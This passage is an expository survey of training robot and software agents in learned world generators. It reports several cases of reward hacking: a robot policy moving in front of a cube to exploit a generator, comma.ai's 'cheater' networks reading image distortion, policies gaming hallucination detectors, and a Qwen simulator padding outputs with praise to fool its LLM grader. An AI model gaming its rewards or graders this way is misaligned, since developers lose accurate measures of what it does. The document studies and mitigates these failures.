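Liu and colleagues reduced one recognisable fault in two ways. Video generators often show a robot succeeding when its actions would narrowly have failed. Starting from Cosmos-Predict 2, an existing video generator, the researchers added recordings of near misses, about 50 per task. They also changed the loss so that the generator had to predict the reward as well as the picture:

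L = L_video + λ Σₜ (r̂ₜ − rₜ)²,

where rₜ is the recorded reward at step t, r̂ₜ is the predicted one, and λ sets how much the reward counts. In a test with a real robot, 90% of the generated videos then ended in success or failure as the real run had. Without the near misses the figure was 54%, and without the reward term it was 80%. Nobody had to find out which weights caused the false successes. The test measured outcomes only, so other changes in the videos could have gone unnoticed.

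The researchers then trained a policy in this world to put a cup on a plate and push a cube into a dustpan. In the cube task, the policy learned to exploit the generator by moving in front of the cube, a movement the generator modelled badly. The researchers ran the policy on the robot, added the new recordings to the data and trained a second generator. A policy trained in the second world pushed more precisely.

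| Task | Before practice | After the first generator | After the second generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Cube | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Each success rate comes from 30 attempts with the real robot. The second round therefore added four successes per task, and luck may explain part of the gain. The description of the exploit is based on example videos, with no count of how often it occurred before and after.

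Both generators were trained from the same earlier checkpoint, the second on a larger data set, so an audit of the first would not carry over to the second. Training a generator for one task took about four hours on eight GPUs, which is quick enough to repeat but much slower than changing a number in a file. Liu and colleagues also restarted the policy from its original version in each round, so the second policy could not inherit the first one's tendency to move in front of the cube.

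### Worlds that change during training

In Luo and colleagues' system, the generator changes while the policy is still practising in it. A robot removes blocks from a tower, tosses a ball into a bucket or plays tabletop curling, and its latest runs go into the generator's training data. Meanwhile, other computers use the generator to return to earlier moments in those runs and try different actions. The system saves each new version of the generator as a numbered snapshot.

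To measure the effect of these updates, the researchers replayed the recorded actions from 64 curling episodes in the original and updated generators and compared the frames with the real video. The average error fell by a third, and the error fell in every episode. In one episode, the original generator moved a stone from the centre of the target to its edge, and brought a second stone into the target while the real one was still sliding. The updated generator made neither mistake. But the 64 episodes were part of the data used for the updates, so this test cannot reveal new artifacts in other situations.

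A policy's behavior changes as it learns, and it soon reaches situations that the generator's original training recordings hardly cover. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, a robot hit the bucket with 25.6% of its throws before training. After training, it hit with 26.7% when they kept the generator fixed and 40.0% when they kept updating it.

*ObsSpec* (2026) measured the same effect in text. Its generator predicts what a software tool will return, so that a language-model agent can continue without waiting for the tool. The researchers froze one copy of the generator after 100 steps of the agent's training and kept training another. The frozen copy's predictions were 4.8 percentage points less accurate at step 200 and 9.1 points less accurate at step 500.

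Updating the generator and the policy together is becoming common. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) treats it as part of the training loop, and *CoMAP* (2026) does it for language-model agents, training its generator on actions the agent has actually carried out. *WoVR* (2026) refines its generator only occasionally, to keep it matched to the policy without destabilizing training. Less frequent updates would also give an auditor fewer versions of the generator to check.

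### Freezing a version

However, a saved checkpoint, like a saved copy of a program, does not change. Developers who want a stable world can keep using one checkpoint instead of retraining, and audit that version. Any artifacts in it will remain for as long as they use it.

A generator's artifacts need not stay the same for the whole training run. Luo and colleagues have each search use the newest snapshot of the generator available when it starts and keep that snapshot until it ends, so all the actions a search compares are affected by the same artifacts. But the policy learns from many searches, which may have used different snapshots. It could learn a bad behavior from an artifact in an early snapshot and keep it for a while after an update has removed the artifact. An auditor who finds such a behavior would need to know which snapshot produced which training examples.

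As the ball-tossing result suggests, a policy that keeps improving in a frozen world may spend more and more time where that world is least accurate. A hand-built simulator has a related weakness. Luo and colleagues point out that fitting a physics engine to real measurements normally adjusts only its parameters, such as friction, not the form of its rules. If the real gripper has a flexible finger and the rules treat it as rigid, no friction value will make the simulated finger bend. A programmer can write a new rule for the finger, but only after noticing the problem.

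### How an engine update broke a task

Hand-built simulators also change in unexpected places. After MuJoCo 3.0.0 came out in October 2023, users reported in the original GitHub issue that collisions had stopped working in Gymnasium's Pusher task, the one with the lighter-than-air object. The physics engine had changed, although nobody had edited the task.

MuJoCo's developers attributed this to the task's model of the arm and the object, not to the engine. GitHub's *Fix for the collision problem in the pusher environment* traces the problem to line 69 of the file pusher.xml, which gave part of the object a density of 0.00001. In MuJoCo's usual units, that is about 100,000 times less dense than air. The artifact had been in the file all along, but people could still use the task because older versions of the engine could handle the value.

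The fix took one line, but the maintainers had to decide which version should receive it. One suggested fixing version 5 before its full release. Another objected that a preview of version 5 was already out and researchers might be using it. He or she proposed waiting for a version 6 and blocking the task under MuJoCo 3 in the meantime. The maintainers put the fix into version 5, and the Farama Foundation's *Pusher* page lists version 4 as incompatible with MuJoCo 3.0.0 and later. According to EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation of another simulation library, trying to run version 4 with those releases now produces an error message.

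An engine update can therefore change behaviour in a file that nobody edited, much as retraining meant to repair a gripper can change a door handle. The engine update is easier to undo and explain. Anyone could reinstall the older engine and watch the collisions work again, then look for the cause by changing one value at a time. Reloading an old checkpoint also undoes a retraining, but it brings back the original fault, and developers cannot keep the better grip while reversing only the weights that made the handle stick.

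Smaller shifts are routine when a simulator is updated. According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page, the engine's exact behaviour changes slightly between versions because of the order of arithmetic operations.

### What a changelog tells an auditor

Software developers usually publish a changelog, a list of what they changed in each version. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) often names the affected part, explains the reason and describes how to restore the old behaviour. For example, version 3.3.3 began to read the colour format of texture files correctly, so some textures now look different unless users change one setting. An auditor can tell from this entry that a policy that uses camera images needs new tests, while one that receives only joint angles does not.

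Some changes to a simulator cannot be turned off. In version 3.3.6, the developers altered the results of RK4, one of the engine's methods for calculating the next time step. They considered the change a bug fix and provided no setting to reverse it. A user who needs the old results has to keep the old version, but at least knows why the results changed.

Updates to hand-written simulator code can also introduce artifacts. In MuJoCo 3.1.0, two boxes stopped registering contact if one was deeply embedded in the other. The developers fixed this six days later, in version 3.1.1, and recorded the fault and the version that introduced it. An auditor can use that record to identify which training runs to distrust.

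A changelog covers only what the developers know about and think is worth mentioning. The entry for MuJoCo 3.0.0 lists eight breaking changes, most of them with instructions for adapting old code, but none mentions very light objects. Anyone who relied on the changelog and skipped the tests would have missed the broken Pusher task.

A generator's developers can also keep records, such as which recordings they added, how they changed the loss and which checkpoint resulted. These records describe the training, but finding out how the generated world changed takes further tests. Comparing the old and new weights helps little, since no single weight controls the gripper, and average scores narrow the search only slightly. An auditor who learns that a new checkpoint was trained on 500 more recordings of firm grips knows to test the parcels again, but has no particular reason to test the door handles.

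## How agents come to rely on artifacts

An artifact that nobody tests for, such as a door handle that sticks to a gripper after retraining, harms an agent only if the agent learns to rely on it. To use an artifact as a cue, the agent must be able to perceive it. A policy that receives only joint angles cannot use a parcel's brightness, and JPEG compression may erase a faint pattern from camera images before they reach the network. The artifact must also predict reward or the correct action. Finally, it must be easier to learn than the feature the developers intended, because training strengthens whatever raises the reward soonest. Once the agent gets most of the reward by using the cue, learning anything else adds little reward.

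### How often a cue appears

Suppose an agent has to pick the right one of two labelled parcels. It cannot read labels yet, but in some rollouts the rendering code draws the target slightly brighter, and the agent has begun to reach for the brighter parcel. It sometimes misjudges the small difference, so it succeeds in 90% of the rollouts that contain the artifact. In the others the parcels look alike, and guessing gives it 50%. If the artifact appears in a share q of rollouts, the overall success rate is s = 0.5 + 0.4q, and the correlation between artifact and success is

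r = 0.4 · √(q(1 − q)) / √(s(1 − s)).

The table is also based on the assumption that an agent able to read labels would succeed 95% of the time. The last column gives the number of rollouts an auditor needs for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% significance level.

| Rollouts with the artifact | Correlation with success | Success from brightness alone | Still to gain from reading labels | Rollouts the auditor needs |
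|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.11 | 50.8% | 44.2 points | About 620 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 70% | 25 points | About 40 |
| 100% | Undefined | 90% | 5 points | No number is enough |

An artifact that appears in half of the rollouts is much easier for the auditor to find than one that appears in 2%. It is also far more useful to the agent, and it removes nearly half of the agent's incentive to learn to read the labels. If the artifact is always present, the agent has almost no reason to learn to read them, and the auditor's logs contain no rollouts without the artifact for comparison. The auditor then has to generate some, which in a hand-built simulator may mean changing one line of rendering code.

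The agent has two further advantages over an auditor. An auditor must think to record brightness before testing for a link with it, whereas training adjusts the network's response to everything in the picture at once. Training also usually involves far more rollouts than anyone inspects.

Errors that favour no particular action are less dangerous. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that random reward errors with an average of zero do not bias the direction of learning in REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. They add scatter, which shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. If a generator scores dropped parcels as delivered about as often as the reverse, whatever the agent does, training can average out these errors, but it cannot average out an error that always rewards the same movement.

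### When the agent can bring the artifact about

The parcel agent cannot make the rendering code brighten a parcel more often, so an artifact that starts in 2% of rollouts stays at 2%. But the frequency of an exploit depends on the policy. Suppose swinging the gripper fast enough to pass through the bars of a shelf also raises success from 50% to 90%, and the agent initially does this in 2% of rollouts. One standard policy update multiplies the odds of each choice by e^(ηR), where R is the choice's average reward and η sets the step size. The odds of a fast swing against a slow one then grow by a factor of e^(0.4η) per update. With η = 1, about 20 updates take the fast swing from 2% of rollouts to 98%.

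The correlation between the exploit and success rises to about 0.45 during training, then falls to 0.18 because almost all rollouts use the exploit by then. An auditor who looks only at the finished policy could mistake the fast swing for normal behavior.

Before any of this can happen, the agent has to stumble on the exploit often enough. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often, using small language models that play text puzzles. A key usually opens the chest in these puzzles, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice for most chests. The researchers controlled how often the models had seen anyone switch to the hammer at that point, then trained them by reinforcement learning on groups of attempts at the same puzzle. This method rewards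 an attempt for doing better than its group's average, so the models learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it uses the hammer and wins.

The expected number of such groups, which the researchers calculated before training, predicted which of 400 runs would learn to switch. The chance of learning was 10% with about 10 expected groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. When the models had seen the switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch even rarer because the key kept earning rewards. With four or eight times as much practice, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned the switch.

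The hammer was the right answer in these puzzles, but an exploit that earns reward should spread in much the same way. Suppose an untrained agent finds an exploit in one rollout in 10,000. About 0.08% of groups of eight rollouts would contain it, so it would take roughly 350,000 rollouts to produce 35 groups that do. The threshold of 35 will differ in other systems, since it varied with learning rate and model size even in the puzzles. Still, rarity offers protection only up to a certain amount of training. Box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena, for instance, took 380 million games to appear.

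Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also found that the outcome was mostly all or nothing. The model learned to switch on none of the nine rules they tested in 138 of 210 runs, on all nine in 53, and on some but not all in 19. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of doing so rose by 93 percentage points. An agent that learns an exploit in one place may therefore try it in places where nobody has seen it work.

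A theoretical result suggests that better engineering will not remove exploits altogether. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a training world exploitable if it reverses the order of two policies, so that

ρ(π) > ρ(π′) but ρ̂(π′) > ρ̂(π),

with ρ again for the intended world and ρ̂ for the training world. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, unless the training world ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same score. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states and actions and does not depend on who or what produced the faulty rules, so it applies to written code as well as to learned networks.

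The theorem does not show how large the reversal is or whether training would ever reach it, and the two policies involved might be nearly identical. The paper therefore also defines a weaker standard that tolerates small reversals. It uses the simulation lemma to derive a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before larger reversals become possible.

### comma.ai's leaning signposts

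The clearest recorded case of a cue comes from comma.ai. The company sells a device for ordinary cars that runs openpilot, driver-assistance software that steers and controls speed. According to *comma.ai openpilot*, a profile of the system, openpilot works with more than 325 car models and has over 20,000 users.

The company wanted a network that learns to drive from recordings of people driving, but predicting the human's path was not enough. On a straight road, a human will most likely drive straight on, whether they are in the middle of the lane or 10 centimetres off centre. A network that copies this does not learn to steer back to the centre, so wind and steering lag gradually push the car out of position.

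The network therefore had to practise recovering, and for that it needed a simulator. comma.ai decided against a game-like world such as CARLA, which would have limited practice to the situations that CARLA can show. Instead it took real video and changed each image to look as if the car had moved sideways. A short piece of geometry did the work, on the assumption that everything in the picture lies flat on the road. For a level camera at height h, a sideways move of d shifts a point that appears y pixels below the horizon from x to

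x′ = x − d · y/h.

This is correct for lane markings, but a signpost should shift by the same number of pixels from top to bottom, because all of it is about equally far away. The formula shifts its base more than its top, so the post leans. With the camera 1.2 metres above the road, moving the camera 10 centimetres tilts the post by about 5 degrees.

During training, the simulator pushed the car off course, and the network had to predict the path back to where the human had driven. Both the image distortion and the correct path depended on how far the car was from the human's path, and in which direction. An undistorted image meant that the car was already on that path, and a distorted one showed how far to steer and which way. The networks learned to read the distortion because that was much easier than learning where people drive in a given scene. comma.ai called these models "cheaters".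 They performed well in the simulator, but real camera images don't have this distortion, however far the car has drifted. On real roads, the networks therefore always predicted that the car was on the ideal path and never corrected a mistake.

This artifact was stable and easy to inspect, and comma.ai knew which assumption caused it and exactly how it misled the networks. But knowing the cause was little help, because the only repair was to replace the whole method. A correct picture requires the distance to every object and an image of whatever the original camera could not see, and comma.ai judged a simulator without obvious artifacts too hard to build.

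The company restricted what the driving network could perceive instead. It first trained a vision network on undistorted video to summarise each scene as a list of numbers, v, from which a second network could predict the human's path. It then froze the vision network and trained a new driving network in the simulator, using only v as input. Tests indicated that v still contained information about the distortion, so comma.ai added a penalty on information. In its usual form, such a penalty changes the loss to

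L = L_path + β · KL(q(v | image) ‖ p(v)),

where q is the spread of values that the network gives v for one image, p is a fixed reference distribution and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the KL term is an upper limit on how much information v carries about the image. In undistorted video, the lean of a signpost never helps to predict the path, so recording it costs information and earns nothing. With the right β, the vision network dropped it, and the resulting driving model worked both in the simulator and on the road.

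comma.ai later set the limit at about 700 bits. An uncompressed image of 256 by 128 pixels, the size of each camera view in the company's later generator, takes up about 786,000 bits. Such a tight limit could also remove details that matter on rare occasions, and it did not end the problem. A later release of openpilot still included better measures against cheating, to stop the car from hugging one side of its lane.

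### From reprojection to a learned simulator

comma.ai did eventually improve the geometry. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe a reprojective simulator that estimates the distance to each point in the image, moves the points in three dimensions and redraws the scene from the new position. It fills the gaps from earlier frames and by inpainting, which means inventing plausible content for the missing areas. Wrong distances, invented areas and reflections at night all left artifacts, so the company usually kept simulated movements under 4 metres. Some artifacts still varied with the distance between the real and simulated camera positions, and driving models still exploited them.

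The same researchers also trained a driving model in a learned world generator. This generator predicts both the next frame and the path the car should take, which serves as the correct action. To make this path lead back from a mistake, the researchers gave the generator recorded frames from a few seconds later, which show where the human driver ended up. They compared the driving model with one trained in the reprojective simulator and one that had only copied recorded driving.

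| Training | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane-change tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Reprojective simulator | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Learned world generator | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

Practice in either simulator made a very large difference, and one failed lane change is too little evidence to rank the two simulators. The comparison shows that a driving model can learn to recover in a generated world about as well as in a reprojected one. It does not isolate the effect of artifacts, because the model that only copied recordings failed because it had not practiced recovering, and nobody varied the artifacts while keeping everything else the same. It also does not compare purely hand-written rules with a learned network, since the reprojective simulator relied on estimated distances and inpainted areas.

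comma.ai then moved to the generator in two steps. In *openpilot 0.10*, the generator supplied the paths while the reprojective simulator still supplied the pictures. *openpilot 0.11*, from March 2026, took both from the generator. comma.ai describes its driving model as the first robotics agent fully trained in a learned simulation to reach ordinary users, as far as it knows.

Drivers on the test version of the software now choose the learned speed control over the older adaptive cruise control, and the new model is better at settling on a sensible speed on highways. The company attributes the improvement to the new simulator's wider range of speed changes. The old simulator could show only small changes, so the model had hardly practised accelerating from a standstill. This is a good argument for the generator, but it doesn't show whether the new model relies on fewer artifacts.

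The company comma.ai claims that a policy will not exploit a simulator's artifacts as long as the policy is smaller than the simulator. Its generator has 2 billion weights and learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving, while the driving policy is a small network. The reasoning seems to be that a small network cannot represent all the artifacts of a much larger one. But it may not need to, since one useful artifact is enough. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent had only 1,088 weights, yet it found a way to stop monsters from firing in a generated game far more complex than the agent.

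The difference in training method may better explain comma.ai's success. Its driving model learns to copy the actions that the generator recommends and is not rewarded for steering the generator into a strange state, so it has little reason to learn exploits. It could still learn to rely on cues. For instance, if the generator has seen the next few seconds, traces of them could appear in the current frame, and the model could learn to use them. Reinforcement learning removes the protection against exploits because it rewards any action that leads to success on screen.

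### Robot policies that succeed only on screen

Robotics researchers have run into this problem repeatedly. *WoVR* describes the typical failure in grasping tasks, where the gripper takes hold of an object in the generated video but misses it when the real robot carries out the same actions.

The *WoVR* experiments used a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers built a generator from an existing video model with about 5 billion weights. A small classifier rewarded each generated frame in which the task appeared complete, so a grasp that succeeded only in the generated video could earn as much reward as a real one. Most tests used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO is a program, so the researchers could check how often the policy really succeeded.

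In the first stage of training, the success rate in the generated world could keep climbing while the rate in LIBERO lagged behind. The training world's error, e(π), was growing as the policy improved. To counter this, the researchers started some rollouts from recorded frames just before a critical moment, such as one at which the current policy tends to fail, so that the generator had less time to drift before that moment. They also paused training midway, recorded the improved policy in LIBERO and trained the generator further on the new recordings.

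The table gives success rates for policies that had first copied a single demonstration of each task. Spatial and Object are two groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Practice | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Fixed generator, 1,500 recordings | 75.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| Fixed generator, 2,500 recordings | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| Updated generator, all rollouts from the beginning of the task | 81.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
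| Updated generator, some rollouts from critical moments | 84.2% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

Giving the generator another 1,000 recordings of the original policy added only 1.7 points to the average. When the additional 1,000 recordings showed the improved policy's new behavior instead, the average was 5 points higher for the same total number of recordings.

Most of the improvement, however, came from practice in a generator that the researchers never updated. Its artifacts limited what the policy learned, but a lot of practice in a flawed generator can still help more than a little practice in LIBERO itself. Across four groups of tasks, the full method raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. A policy that spent the same 2,500 rollouts practising directly in LIBERO, without the generator or its artifacts, reached only 44.6%.

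The gains carried over to real robots. On a Franka arm, successes rose from 46 to 72 out of 90 attempts at picking up a banana, picking up bread and opening a drawer. On a less precise arm, the AgileX Piper, they rose from 14 to 26 out of 90 attempts at three other tasks.

### Lower rewards for doubtful video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, kept the generator fixed and tried to make its hallucinations less profitable. They trained a second network to judge each generated clip of eight frames, given the robot's actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout. For its training examples, they replayed recorded actions in the generator and compared the result with the real video. The comparison covered the appearance of the scene, the distances to objects, the paths of movement and the general image quality. The network learned to predict a score H between 0 and 1,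 with higher values for worse hallucinations, and the researchers reduced the reward accordingly:

R̂ = (1 − αH) · R.

With α = 0.3, an apparent success in a clip that scores 0.5 earns 0.85 instead of 1. The discount affects training because a believable success earns more than a doubtful one. The training method compares rollouts within a group and rescales the differences, so discounting all of them equally would change nothing.

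Chen and colleagues tested the detector on 50 clips, 18 of which human judges had marked as hallucinated. It scored 0.94, where guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary image quality scored 0.31, which means that hallucinated clips tended to look slightly better than faithful ones. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to judge a training world by how good it looks.

The effect on the policy was mixed. All the figures below are for LIBERO after 200 training steps.

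| Tasks | Before practice | Fixed generator, full reward | Fixed generator, reduced reward (α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |

The discount helped clearly on the Spatial tasks and slightly on the Object tasks, although the version without it was ahead on Object at step 120. On Goal, where hallucinations built up more severely, the discount lowered the result until the researchers raised α, which sets its strength, to 1 and reached 66.2%. Choosing the strength for each group of tasks after seeing the scores makes any method look better, and developers of a household robot would have to choose it with fewer tests. On a real G1 robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for a version of the *WoVR* method and 27 before practice, but differences this small could easily be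 luck.

The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the same difficulty for filters in general, because strict ones discard useful practice and loose ones let in situations that the generator cannot predict. A detector also gives the policy something new to exploit, since training then favours movements that produce both a false success and a low hallucination score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-chosen measures may miss some kinds of hallucination, and if the detector stays fixed for long enough, the policy may learn to exploit those kinds. The updated recordings in *WoVR* avoid this weakness because they show what really happened, but somebody has to run the robot to collect them.

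How accurate a generator has to be therefore depends on how strongly training optimises against it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a learned simulator may be good enough to rank policies yet unsafe for optimising them. When ten finished policies are ranked, there are only ten chances that one will exploit an error in the simulator, and none of them was trained in it. Reinforcement learning tries many variations and keeps those that score best.

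Some researchers already decide case by case whether a generator is accurate enough to train a policy with rewards. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which uses generated worlds to help robots retain earlier skills while they learn new ones, includes a method for this kind of training. The researchers judged one of their generators, A2World, too inaccurate for the method, so they used A2World only to rehearse earlier tasks, which involves no reward.

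## Worlds that combine written rules with learned generation

Developers who distrust a generator can limit how much of the world it controls. They can have a language model write the world as ordinary code before training starts, use written rules for the dynamics and a neural network to render the images, or have a second model monitor the generator as it runs. Each design keeps some of the properties claimed for hand-built simulators: traceable causes, repeatable runs, independence from a prompt, and local repairs.

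### Code written by a language model

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 1,000 small worlds for agents that work through software tools, in areas such as shopping, travel and finance. GPT-5 started from a short description of each service and wrote ten tasks, a database to hold the state, sample records, and a Python program containing the tools the agent calls. When an agent cancels an order, the program changes a record in the database, and later queries read the changed record. Generating a hundred worlds cost about $57.

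The prompt affects a world only while GPT-5 is writing its code. After that the world is a fixed program, and an auditor can read it, print its state or change one line without affecting the other 999 worlds. But the worlds average 1,985 lines each, or about two million in total, so someone reading 300 lines an hour would need more than three working years to read them all.

The project checked the code automatically by running it. If a component crashed, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again, up to five times. This check would miss bugs that don't cause a crash, such as a refund rule that pays out twice. Two language models inspected 100 of the finished worlds, and one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. They judged that bugs made 14% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible, so an agent could act correctly and still receive no reward. These figures are rough, since the two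 models' bug counts differed considerably (4.1 and 2.7 per world).

Worlds by the same writer might also share faults. Wang and colleagues found almost no functions that appeared in more than one world, and the tool names hardly overlapped. This rules out copying, but the writer could still have left the same things out of each world. In a manual inspection, 44% of the bugs came from unusual inputs that the code did not handle, such as a missing value.

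Suppose that many of the shops accept an order for minus three items and credit the customer's account. The researchers trained their agents on 526 of the worlds. An exploit that worked in only one of them would affect about 0.2% of an agent's practice, but one that worked in 200 would affect 38%. Adding worlds dilutes the quirks of each one but not a quirk they all share. However, once somebody notices that the code doesn't check for negative quantities, a short program can search all two million lines for other places where the check is missing.

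In all the worlds, a badly formatted tool call ended the rollout with a reward of −1. Wang and colleagues think this discouraged agents from declining to use a tool. Their middle-sized agent dropped from 76.4 to 70.8 on tests of resistance to hallucination, where declining can be correct. The smaller and larger agents barely changed, so the evidence is weak.

*Agent-World* (2026), a separate project with a similar name, relied on one model even more heavily. GPT-OSS-120B searched for material to build the worlds, wrote the tasks, code and scoring rubrics, and later diagnosed why agents failed. If such a model gets the rules for partial refunds wrong, the mistake can enter both the code and the rubric, and the model may then diagnose a failure in an agent that handled the refund correctly.

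Language models can also write physics worlds. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini 4 Argon built a MuJoCo copy of a pedal bin so that a four-legged robot could practise stepping on the pedal to throw away soda cans. An auditor can look up the hinge stiffness in such a copy, but checking that value requires measuring the real bin.

### Who decides that the task is done

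In *Agent World Model*, code runs the world, but a language model decides the reward. It judges each rollout from the agent's actions and a program's comparison of the database before and after. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 judge 100 rollouts five times each, it gave inconsistent verdicts on about 9% of them. With two other models as judges, the figures were 18% and 24%. The same rollout can therefore earn a different reward if it is judged again, even though the program that runs the world is deterministic.

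The researchers accepted this because checks written purely in code sometimes failed agents because of faults in the world, and agents trained with those checks did worse. Their experiments also allow an unusually direct comparison with generated worlds, since they trained the same agents with the same tasks and tools in worlds where GPT-5 made up each tool's response. The table gives overall scores on BFCLv3, a test of tool use, with sizes in billions of weights.

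| Agent | Before training | GPT-5 makes up the responses | Code world, judge sees only the rollout | Code world, judge also sees database changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 54.9 | 55.5 | 51.9 | 64.5 |
| 8 billion | 53.8 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 65.9 |
| 14 billion | 61.3 | 67.7 | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The full version of the code worlds won at every size, and it also won on the two other tests. But when the judge could not see the database, the code worlds lost to the made-up responses at two of the three sizes. Consistent responses alone apparently helped little. Most of the advantage seems to come from having a stored state against which somebody can check the agent's success. (A world of made-up responses has no such database, so its judge presumably had to rely on the rollout as well.)

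### Environments simulated in text

GPT-5 had no special training as a simulator, which may have put the made-up worlds at a disadvantage. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents two language models trained for this purpose on more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, search engines, phone apps and other software. Given a prompt, the history and the agent's action, each model writes the text the software would return, much as other learned world generators produce frames.

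No program runs behind the text, so if an agent deletes a file, the deletion is recorded only in the conversation. On the Qwen Team's own test, which compares each simulated response with the real one, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100. Its lowest score was 37.8, for imitating search engines. Some errors are easier to establish in text than in video, because an auditor can check whether a file's contents match the real ones exactly. The model also writes out its reasoning before each response, which may give an auditor a clue to the cause of an error, although this reasoning does not necessarily match the computation that produced the answer.

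One artifact arose from the simulator's own training. A language model graded the simulated responses, and the simulator learned to exploit this grader by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its grade without making the response more accurate. An agent trained on such responses could overestimate how often its actions succeed. The Qwen Team countered this by grading some responses with fixed rules and giving no credit for such praise where the correct output was known exactly.

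A learned simulator's prompt strongly affects how much agents improve by practicing in it. The Qwen Team trained agents to use software tools in simulated worlds, and wrote instructions for each world that described its hidden state and specified certain errors or incomplete results. Practice in the simulator raised scores on the Tool Decathlon test from 32.4 to 36.1 with these instructions, but lowered them to 31.5 without them. On MCPMark, another test, the gain was 12.3 points with instructions and 3.1 without. Changing an instruction can also repair the world without retraining the simulator, for example by stating that the disk has only 2 gigabytes free. But the model may not follow the new instruction in every rollout, and the change may affect other responses.

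The Qwen Team combined generated text with stored facts to train search agents. Each of 1,000 fictional worlds had a database of 300 to 500 rows, and ordinary database queries produced the correct answers to the tasks. The simulator wrote search results and web pages around these facts. It had instructions to keep the full answer out of the summaries in the search results, so that the agent had to open pages.

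Leaving the answer out of the search summary was a deliberate artifact, since real search engines often include it. Agents trained in the fictional worlds went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to 4, while agents trained with a live search engine dropped to 1.5. The agents from the fictional worlds scored higher on real searches, 50.3 against 45.6, so they learned a useful habit from the artifact.

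The Qwen Team also asks whether agents trained in the simulated tool worlds improved by exploiting the simulator's artifacts, and says that testing in real environments "eliminates this concern". Such tests show that the improvement carries over, but they don't eliminate the concern, because an agent can improve overall and still keep habits from the simulator, as the extra page visits show. In another task, a habit like that might only waste time.

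In *The Forecast Is Not the Weather*, the essayist neosimbionte proposes a stricter division. A small program would hold whatever must stay true, such as bank balances and free seats, and a language model with read-only access would write the messages. A third component would reject any message that contradicted the program. If a flight had no seats left, the wording of the refusal could vary, but the agent could never receive a confirmation. Neosimbionte suggests testing this on one small booking world and acknowledges that the extra parts may be unnecessary. The component that checks messages would probably also have to be a language model, and could make mistakes.

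### A written car in a generated street

comma.ai's driving simulator already has a similar division. A written vehicle model calculates how the car moves, and a learned generator draws what the camera sees. In simplified notation,

p′ = v(p, a, k) and o′ ~ P_θ(o′ | h, p′),

where p is the car's position and orientation, a is the steering and acceleration that the policy requests, and k stands for settings such as the delay before the steering responds. The history h contains earlier images and positions. The action a does not appear in the second formula, because the generator receives only the resulting position. As *Learning to Drive from a World Model* points out, developers can therefore change the vehicle's settings without retraining the generator.

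This removes one group of artifacts. A generator that received the steering command directly would have to learn from recordings how quickly a car turns, and might turn the car at the wrong rate in rare situations or fail to respond to the command. In comma.ai's design, an auditor who suspects that the car responds too quickly can read the delay, change it and replay the same commands. The developers also vary the vehicle's behaviour, including the effect of wind, so that the policy does not depend on one exact response. This variation probably has a limit, because with a very long delay the car might weave in ways that hardly occur in the recordings, and the generator would have to draw views for which it has little data.

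The picture may also fail to follow the calculated position. Researchers at comma.ai moved the simulated car half a metre sideways over five seconds (25 steps) and used another network to estimate the movement from the generated images. Across 1,500 rollouts, the images showed the car moving in the right direction but not the full distance. A policy trained on such images might learn to steer back too strongly, because a small shift on screen would be paired with the correction for a larger one.

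Only the written position gave the researchers an exact number to compare with the picture. The network that measured the picture was less exact, misplacing lane lines by 16 centimetres on average on real video. If it consistently underestimated sideways movement, averaging over many rollouts would not correct the error.

The generator still produces everything except the car's own motion. Compressing the images loses detail. When the researchers compressed real video in the same way, the measuring network's average error in forward speed rose from 0.46 to 0.59 metres per second. The researchers also had to train the generator on deliberately noisy histories to limit the build-up of errors from frame to frame. No written rule controls the traffic lights, so even an accurate vehicle model cannot correct their timing. In one published example, the generator turns a light green to match the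 later recorded frames that guide it.

### A generator with a supervisor

Genie 4's additional component is another learned model. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the scene, divides a task into steps and checks whether each step was completed correctly. Mynavi News adds that the model bases these checks on the generated video and revises the plan when the world changes or a user intervenes. In the robotics experiments, Google DeepMind used the larger Gemini 4 Argon to write the plan, which Genie 4 received as text captions while generating the scene.

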